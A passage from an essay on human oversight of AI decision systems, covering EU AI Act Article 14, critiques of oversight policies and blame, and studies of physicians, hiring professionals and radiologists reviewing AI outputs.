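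For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This lets fewer false matches through, though the gain is smaller if the same faces tend to fool both people. The rule doesn't recover matches the system missed, and if each person rejects some true matches, requiring both to agree will lose more of them. That seems a reasonable trade-off when the danger is arresting the wrong person.

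The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they assume abilities people don't have. The evidence suggests that people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding when to override it. Green adds that the policies can also do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm without dealing with its faults.

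The first part of the objection is too general if it means that oversight never works. The reviewers of court default judgments mentioned earlier caught most of the AI's mistakes, and radiologists in the German screening study found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Results vary so much between tasks that a single policy for all of them will be wrong about some. Green's own proposal takes this into account by requiring an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A good pipeline test would supply the evidence about oversight, but it can't show that the government should be using an algorithm for that purpose at all.

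In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, even though that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

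If a hospital concludes that a physician who approved a wrong draft after twenty seconds should have caught the error, it may change nothing else, and the next physician will miss the next error. Testing with planted errors offers some protection against this because it shows how many physicians miss the same error. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each one. One person's carelessness is a poor explanation for missing an error that most competent colleagues also miss.

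Readers should still bear some responsibility, because patients need someone who will answer for a decision, and a physician who never had to might check less carefully. A fair rule would hold readers to the standard that similar readers reach when tested under the same conditions, and leave responsibility for the remaining errors with the hospital and the maker that chose those conditions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated, and the researchers had programmed another to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either version, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.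 Decisions made with the fair version were less biased by gender, though participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

This is strong evidence against relying on individual overseers to remove discrimination, and the participants worked in the relevant professions. The task may partly explain the failure. An overseer who looks at one candidate at a time has little chance of noticing that an AI favours men, just as the loan officer in the earlier example couldn't see the pattern in thirty rejections. A company could test for this bias by giving the AI pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. This standalone test is probably the better place to start, since correcting the AI reduced bias in the experiment and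 oversight did not. The company would still have to compare the final decisions, because a biased reader can make a discriminatory decision even when the AI's recommendation is fair.

Another response to all three objections is to stop asking people to check every output. In an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar says the profession is stuck "between distrust and dependence". If an AI handled some scans entirely by itself, testing the AI alone on those scans would test the whole pipeline for them, and nobody could mistake a radiologist's hurried approval for a safeguard. The hospital would then have to test how well it divides the scans, because no radiologist would check a scan showing cancer if it went to the AI by mistake.
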